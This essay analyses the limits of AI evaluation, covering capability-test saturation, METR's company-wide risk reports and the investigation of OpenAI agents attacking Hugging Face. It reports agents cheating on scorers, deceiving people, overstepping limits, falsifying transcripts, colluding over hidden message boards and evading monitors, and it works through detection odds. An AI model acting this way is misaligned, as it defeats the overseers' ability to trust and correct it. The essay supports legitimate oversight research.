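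The July version would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas in which states have done most to support evaluation. A related draft would have blocked for three years any state laws on how developers build models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal proposal so far on frontier AI safety but thought that overriding the states made it harmful on balance. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, also objected, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one consistent standard and that conflicting state rules burden small firms most.

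A ban on stricter state laws could entrench a weak practice. If Congress set a low standard but let states exceed it, Illinois could keep its audits and another state could require better tests. Under a ban, only Congress or the new official could raise the standard.

Trahan proposed the first of these arrangements on 19 November. Her outline would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one, expand independent verification, and let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when any bill that has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

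Fathom (2026), a supporter of the bill that has long promoted independent verification of AI, responds to the worry about freezing a practice in place by pointing out that the bill does not prescribe a testing method. Competing verifiers would develop their own, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice. This should keep methods more up to date than a list of tests in a statute. This approach works less well for catastrophic risks, because the failure that exposes a careless verifier might be the catastrophe itself. Verifiers might also compete for clients by being lenient, so the system would depend heavily on how closely the government checked their work before anything went wrong.

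The bill could still have a large effect on capacity. Fathom's chief executive and a Johns Hopkins professor argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) that licensing would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, who now lack trusted outside evidence for pricing the risk. They think the expertise already exists at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and that only the demand is missing. But METR struggled to find researchers even when it had plenty of money, which suggests that demand is not the only constraint. A law could guarantee evaluators an income within a year or two of passing, but training enough of them would probably take longer.

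## Why capability tests weaken as systems pass human experts

If a model completes a task without cheating or having learned the answer in training, it has shown that it can do the task. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability. A failed test indicates that the model lacks an ability only to the extent that a capable model would have passed.

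Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then fails their test. If the test catches 95% of models with the ability, and no model without it passes, the chance drops to about 5%. If weak elicitation means the test catches only 60% of models with the ability, the chance is still about 29%.

Developers have relied heavily on tests that are easier than the dangerous tasks they stand in for. Building a biological weapon is much harder than answering questions about virology, so a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help with the weapon. Once models start to pass such a test, evaluators can no longer use it as an easy way to rule out the danger. They also have no proof that the danger is real, because a model that answers every question may still be of little use in a laboratory.

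### When models outgrow the tasks

METR designed a measure that should last longer than a set of questions because it has no maximum score. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the human completion time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do work that takes a person two hours.

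METR's time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person 16 hours or more. In April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's well-known chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete. A month later, METR published its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a horizon of at least 16 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). When a model completes most of the shorter tasks, its estimate depends heavily on the five long ones, and a single lucky or unlucky run can change it substantially.

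Cheating made the next estimate less reliable, because the result depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
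|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three methods of handling cheating is clearly right. Scoring cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, underrates a model that could have done the task honestly. Scoring it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks, where METR most needed it.

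METR did not consider any of the figures robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but a trend is least reliable when a model improves suddenly, which is also when an evaluator most needs a working test.

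A test suite can also be too easy for some abilities and provide little information about others. In spring 2026, METR reported that where progress is easy to verify, AI agents were finishing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. An AI system would need those skills to evade its developer's control, and scoring them automatically is much harder than checking whether a program runs. In November, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

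### What longer tasks would cost

Evaluators can write longer tasks, but models will outgrow those too. If models start with a horizon of h hours, and horizons double every D months, they will reach a suite's longest tasks, of H hours, after

D × log2(H/h) months.

A suite with tasks of up to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would extend to ten times the 16-hour horizon that Mythos Preview reached. If horizons double every four months, which is close to recent estimates, they would reach the suite's limit in 4 × log2(10), or about 13 months.

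| Longest task | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 160 hours (a month) | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 21 months | 28 months | 49 months |

These figures overstate how long a suite stays useful, because it loses precision well before models can complete its longest task. They also leave out the time it takes to build the suite. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026. If time horizons have doubled every four months since then, a 160-hour suite finished in December would have about four months of use left.

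To use a task in this way, METR has to know how long the task takes people. Getting baselines for 20 tasks of 160 hours each, with three qualified people attempting every task at $150 an hour, would take 9,600 hours and cost $1.44 million. If half the attempts failed and METR had to replace them, the cost would roughly double. The pay and the number of people are assumptions, and the total excludes designing the tasks and running models on them. Even so, METR could afford it with its $71 million in new commitments.

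Finding the people would be harder. The plan needs 60 attempts, each taking a skilled programmer or researcher away from other work for a month, in a field already short of them. If models' horizons double every four months, evaluators would have to make their longest tasks eight times as long each year to stay ahead. The same 20 baselines would then cost about $11.5 million after one year and $92 million after two. By then each task would take a person five years, and models' horizons would exceed that length long before anyone finished.

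Evaluators can avoid some of this expense by estimating how long a task would take people instead of timing them. In MirrorCode, a test built by METR and the research institute Epoch AI, agents must recreate complex existing programs without seeing their source code. Current agents can complete some versions of this task that would take people weeks. Estimating is much cheaper than paying three people to spend those weeks, but the time horizon then depends partly on a guess about human speed.

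Longer tasks also need longer access to the model, and evaluators can't buy that time if the developer is in a hurry. Before OpenAI released Astra, SecureBio agreed to test it in five business days, narrowed the assessment to fit, and then received only four. The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the problem to get worse.

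### A case built on sixteen opinions

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. The company still had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

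Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Most had changed their answer or said they had been thinking of a different threshold, but one never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found other reasons to expect the survey answers to understate the model's capabilities. The survey's title named the threshold it was meant to rule in or out, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities Anthropic did not expect to see. Anthropic also followed up only with people who had given worrying answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

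METR also doubted that staff could judge this well even in a neutral survey. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by about 19%.

Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic asked whether the model could do all of a researcher's job, and AI could greatly speed up research without doing that. Progress might become dangerously fast if AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

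METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of science. Much of this evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could reassure people in May but could not have informed the decision to release. For a more dangerous model, such evidence would have come too late.

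### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's tests had weakened further by August. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

In its earlier review, METR had advised Anthropic to look at measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms used computing power and how much it spent on research. For the next review, METR examined this kind of evidence itself. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. It saw test scores for unreleased models, records of research output and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

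The threshold at issue is an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress, which no test of a single model can measure. The baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and Anthropic crosses the threshold even if it only expects to reach twice that rate (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

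METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, gave the evidence for the estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate used only test scores and had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

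The threshold of two is well inside those ranges. METR had unusually good access and still couldn't say with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. METR's view of what might slow progress also changed several times as it received more information.

The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the estimate itself, pointing out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which can produce a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he thinks the scores show progress about 1.4 times as fast. METR's result held up under most changes to its statistical method, and METR's researchers say the redacted evidence made them more confident. But outsiders can't use that evidence to decide between METR and Ord. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details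 are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

There is little sign that METR found what it was looking for. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its planned stock-market listing that it might "imminently" cross it. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had.

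### Unable to show low risk or high risk

Karnofsky expects Anthropic to spend a long time in what he calls a "grey zone", where it can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. More than nine months after the company applied stricter protections to Opus 4, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models on tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Four of those with the models (about 5%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (7%) of those who had only the internet. Participants with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

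These results don't show that the models were harmless. If about 7% of novices succeed without AI and AI doubles that rate, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need roughly 600 people to detect that difference four times out of five. They would also have to finish sooner, because this trial's models, from mid-2025, were out of date by the time the results appeared.

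A larger trial would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but it would still test only safer substitutes for an attack, because researchers cannot ethically ask participants to make and release a weapon. They have to infer the chance of a successful attack from the results, and people who agree on the results can still disagree about that inference.

Because of this, Karnofsky now says that METR's original proposal overestimated how well capability tests would inform the world about risk. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough for significant danger to be prevented but late enough for the evidence to win support for global action.

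### When a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines behavioural tests most, but it can also undermine capability tests if the model deliberately performs badly.

Evaluators told NPR that they worry models are becoming more aware of when they are being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam went further, writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. METR saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reasoned about its test environment.

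Testers usually measure this awareness by counting how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning, but that count has become harder to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. The drop could mean that the newer model was worse at noticing tests, or that it noticed them without writing it down.

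Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10% of cases when it thought no one was watching. If it recognised none of the tests, evaluators who ran 100 would almost certainly catch it. But if it recognised 95% of them and behaved well in those, it would have a 61% chance of passing all 100. Evaluators would then need about 600 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it. If it recognised every test, no number would be enough. Evaluators don't know what share of tests a model recognises.

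Good behaviour can therefore become a reason for worry. METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour so obviously, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it might become more concerned if later models showed far fewer such faults, since they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence. METR said ordinary testing before release could not settle whether a model had learned to avoid detection, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

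Some evidence about behaviour is still useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems which cheat on a task are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. That judgement covers only current models, and he also said it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the settings in which evaluators tested a model.

### Tests that reach real systems

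Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but more dangerous to run. In 2026, agents in tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute acted against real systems or people outside the test. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training or testing while tightening their controls.

Stronger models make such accidents more likely. Evaluators usually switch off a model's safeguards for a hacking test, which measures the same skills the model would need to escape the test environment. A stronger model can escape through a mistake in the setup that a weaker one would never have noticed.

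Evaluators can cut the test off from the internet and watch it more closely, but the test then differs more from the conditions a real attacker would work in. A capable model may fail because it lacks something it would normally find online, or behave well because the setting is obviously artificial. Pausing testing leaves the developer with fewer results when it has the most reason to doubt its models.

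### What more money would fix

More money and staff would improve many of these tests. Developers and governments could pay for biology trials with 600 participants, staff to watch every risky test, and enough longer tasks for at least another year or so. Anthropic could have improved its survey at almost no cost by asking more people and letting them answer with a percentage. Evaluators would also do better work with 20 business days than with four, though developers have to grant that time.

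Spending can't provide a human baseline for work that no human can do. Time horizons measure a task's length by how long it takes people, and uplift trials rely on people to grade the results. When Anthropic's experts judged Mythos 5.2's research plans, they could still see that its citations were only loosely relevant. But if a system's work were better than anything the graders could produce, they might not be able to tell a brilliant plan from a plausible but mistaken one without carrying it out.

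Tests can remain useful for systems that surpass experts when success is easy to check. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a working attack, and people didn't need to be better hackers than Astra to see that the attack worked. Tests can therefore still reveal some dangerous abilities after they can no longer rule them out. More testing can reduce the chance that evaluators have missed an ability, but it can't exclude the possibility that a better method or a more cooperative model would have revealed one. For this reason, evaluators increasingly also look at how companies use and monitor their models.

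## Assessing companies and incidents as well as models

When evaluators can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they can still ask whether it would use the ability and whether its developer would stop it. METR sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Serious harm requires all three, so evaluators only need to show that one is missing. A system that surpasses human experts would have the means almost by definition, so evaluators would have to show that it lacks the motive or the opportunity.

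### Four companies over one month

METR first tried this on a large scale in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its best internal models and unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

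METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to judge the agents' means. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), agents could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for, run more agents on it and hide this from casual oversight. They were much worse at strategy. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting round the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell which were which. In another trial, Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, but it made nothing in any of four attempts.

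When assessing agents' motives, METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour and instead collected real cases from companies' public and private reports and from its own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the total at 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The most likely motive for a rogue deployment was therefore to finish a task. For example, an agent that had run out of computing power might take more.

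Opportunity depended on the companies' safeguards. Their monitoring had caught many harmful actions, but it varied in quality, and METR's researcher at Anthropic could disable or fool parts of it with modest effort. He had one large advantage over a model, because nobody was reading his notes. If Anthropic had monitored his planning as it can monitor an AI's written reasoning, it would have caught him almost immediately. He thought that a misaligned model might get away with any single action, but that one attempting something significant would need many actions and would give itself away within days or, at most, weeks.

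METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This is reassuring only if the company investigates and treats a shutdown as urgent. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

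METR acknowledges the limits of the exercise. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced these choices, and a reader of its summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

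METR stands by its conclusions, and the public report did not need the companies' approval. But the report has less effect because it does not compare the companies, and one with poor monitoring has little to fear from a finding that monitoring varies.

### Why METR assessed companies instead of releases

Developers and evaluators have usually tested one model at a time, shortly before its release. That timing makes sense for misuse by the public, which can't begin until release, but an agent can misbehave inside the company well before then. METR argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before public deployment, and companies have since relied much more on unreleased models for their own research.

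A test of the model alone also leaves out opportunity. Two companies could use the same model, but one might strictly limit what it may do while the other gives it an engineer's full permissions with no one watching. The model would get the same test scores at both, but the second company would face much greater risk.

Regular assessments also free evaluators from launch schedules, such as the one that left SecureBio four days to test Astra. Evaluators can compare one period with the next and check whether safeguards have kept up with the models. But companies take part voluntarily. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, points out that no federal framework requires independent assessment of these internal risks.

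Periodic assessments can quickly go out of date. METR published its findings nine weeks after the period they covered, and less than two months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't neatly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but it did support METR's warning that the risks were rising. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but at this rate of change even two rounds a year would miss a lot.

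### Reviewing a company's case for safety

In METR's other main method, the company makes the argument and METR looks for faults in it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for possible future obligations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, so in this case a framework clearly encouraged a new kind of evaluation.

Anthropic listed nine ways in which sabotage by Claude Opus 4 could lead to a catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or escaping the company's control. It argued that each contributed little risk. METR assessed the reasoning and evidence for every claim, and whether it agreed with the claim. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions METR expected to rely on in its assessment, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about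 the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk was low. The case for safety had changed by the time METR completed its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Opus 4.6.

| Issue | Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on ability | Anthropic called the model unreliable on complex tasks beyond tens of minutes; METR agreed | Anthropic relied on limits to hidden reasoning and long-term planning; METR agreed but found significant problems in the argument |
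| Ability to hide | METR mostly agreed that the model couldn't reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks | METR was uncertain whether the model could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests |
| Risk of catastrophe from sabotage | METR agreed that it was low | METR agreed that it was "very low but not negligible" |

The conclusion hardly changed, but the support for it weakened. In 2025 Anthropic could argue that the model was too unreliable to carry out a complicated plot. Five months later, the argument relied more on tests of the model's behaviour, and METR worried that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

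Anthropic revised its arguments in response to METR's criticism. In the 2025 review, the number of issues fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier version to 3 significant and 9 minor in the final one. Anthropic's changes to the Opus 4.6 report removed another 2 significant and 6 minor issues. Such revisions can improve a company's argument without making its models safer. METR also learned things that readers of the public report could not. For example, Anthropic told it privately that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

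Some of METR's recommendations would improve safety directly. METR urged Anthropic to extend its monitoring of the coding agent Claude Code from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. It also suggested reserving some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve a model, so that good results would be less likely to reflect training for the test.

Such reviews vary greatly in depth. Anthropic's August 2026 report was 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they call relatively lightweight.

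### Six days at OpenAI

Incidents give evaluators evidence from outside staged tests. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of serious cases. They should find out what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people and what else they might have been willing to do. They should also look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's remedy would address it.

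Investigating an incident requires a lot of access. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

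Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and limited the investigation mainly to the events of 7–13 July.

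They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' reasoning showed their motives. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the most common was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. The agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. Agents that will attack another company for a better score are dangerous in a different way from agents that are trying to gain power, so knowing their motives helps predict what they might do next. A security team could have established what the agents broke into without learning those motives.

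The investigators could say much less about causes. They could not run the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and blocked access even for its own researchers. The terms of their investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that report ran to 37 pages and covered events before and after the attack, while the outside analysis ran to 91 pages. The outside analysis covered a shorter period.

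Readers criticised these limits on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One praised the investigators but refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. This reader wanted a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and a law requiring companies to submit to it after serious incidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned for two days and had invited the investigators back twice when their data proved inadequate. That suggests OpenAI was willing to help, but it also shows that the investigators depended on that willingness.

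### When AI reads the evidence

The three investigators used AI models to do much of the reading because they could not have read everything themselves. If each had spent six eight-hour days only reading, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript. Using the models cost OpenAI about $400,000 at its usual prices.

The investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although it had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description. The AI that analysed the transcript failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no specific evidence that either AI had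 deliberately played down the behaviour.

They caught this error because people checked that case. They could not check every case, so the same leniency may have affected summaries they accepted. An honest mistake and a deliberate cover-up would also look much the same in a summary, and an investigator who needs AI to read the originals can't easily tell them apart.

METR advised Anthropic to use several different AI models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their accuracy. A second model helps only if it catches cases that the first one misses. If two models each miss 10% of serious cases and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%, but if they miss the same cases, together they still miss 10%. For two versions of one model, the combined miss rate is likely to be closer to 10%.

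### What a superhuman system could break

METR considers periodic company assessments much more promising for misalignment than tests of a single model at release, with good reason. A company can have safeguards that hold even against a model that succeeds at every test task. A single contradiction among its transcripts, cloud records and bills could also expose an agent that wanted to stay hidden, and keeping them consistent is harder than most of the tasks evaluators use to score models.

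The argument for relying on these methods still rests on four conditions, and a much more capable system could undermine each of them.

| Condition | Why evaluators need it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | To infer motives and catch plans early | The model reasons without writing, or writes for its readers |
| Truthful records | To reconstruct what happened | The model alters them, or the company withholds them |
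| Detectable incidents | To know that there is something to investigate | The model leaves too few signs |
| Trustworthy AI help | To read more evidence than people can | The AI reader shares the suspect's faults or protects it |

In early 2026, there was firm support for monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. METR learned from the companies that their best models, because of their design, could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. That is stronger evidence than a finding that the written reasoning looks honest. But a company could adopt a different design, and a more capable model may need to write less. METR already had preliminary results suggesting that recent models could sometimes evade monitoring competently with their written reasoning turned off. It had also warned in its 2025 review that a simple misaligned motive might never appear in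 the written reasoning.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write whatever graders reward. The four companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained reasoning to look legible. That assurance does not cover unintentional training, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists among the August report's disclosures that Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

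Agents have already interfered with records. More than 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications that investigators saw were obvious trial runs. Some agents also tried to alter the original source of the transcripts, but investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Better security would make it harder for models to tamper with records, but it would not make a company disclose what it knows. OpenAI's agents had made 15,000 edits to a German wiki in May, using it as a message board. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, OpenAI knew about the edits and declined to disclose them, and the public found out only because two outside researchers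 came across them.

Detection gets harder quickly as agents become more careful. If monitors have a chance p of noticing each suspicious action, and an agent needs n of them, the chance that they notice at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If monitors had a 5% chance of catching an agent on each action, they would catch it about 92% of the time over 50 actions. If the agent learned to hide so well that the chance fell to 0.5%, they would catch it only about 22% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. Real monitors' mistakes are not independent, so detection would be even less likely if an agent found one blind spot it could use repeatedly. METR's researcher expected Anthropic to catch a misaligned model within weeks because the model would have to take so many actions. That argument would be weaker for a system that made fewer mistakes, even if the company's monitoring stayed the same.

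Trustworthy AI help may be the hardest condition to meet. Developers mostly use their own models to monitor each other, which 80,000 Hours compares to setting a spy to catch a spy. The usual defence is to show the monitor staged examples of misbehaviour and see whether it reports them. This catches a careless monitor, and it catches a colluding one as long as the monitor can't distinguish staged cases from real ones. A weaker, older model is less likely to collude but may not understand what a much stronger one is doing.

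These methods can therefore work on more capable systems than task tests can, but probably not on a system that can keep a false account consistent across everything a company records. METR's evidence suggests that agents in early 2026 were well short of that, but it doesn't show when they will get there. The first sign that they have might be that incidents seem to become rarer.

### What carries over from threshold testing

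Much of the existing capacity remains useful. Evaluators still need capability tests to judge means, and some of the cheating that METR used as evidence of motive occurred in its own tests. METR's experience with confidential material and its relationships with developers made the Frontier Risk Report possible. Wijk and Cotra led that report, and three months after it came out they were at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack.

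Skill in making and criticising safety arguments also carries over. Anthropic had to develop threat models to set its capability thresholds, and it applied the same method to a different danger when it listed routes to sabotage. Specialists in biological weapons can contribute less to the study of misaligned agents, but companies will still need them as long as people might misuse models.

Other parts of this capacity hardly exist yet. Investigators need forensic skills that people don't learn from running capability tests, and logs that neither an AI agent nor the company's managers can change. They need developers to preserve the models involved in an incident in a form that outsiders can run safely. They also need AI reviewers with known error rates, which someone other than the developer should measure. Government institutes could take on some of this work, but neither the British nor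 the American one can demand entry to a company after an incident.

Companies would also need new rules for responding to the findings. A capability threshold doesn't specify what a company must do when evaluators find that its monitoring is weak, or that agents with ordinary abilities have a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. The Frontier Risk Report left the response for the companies to decide.
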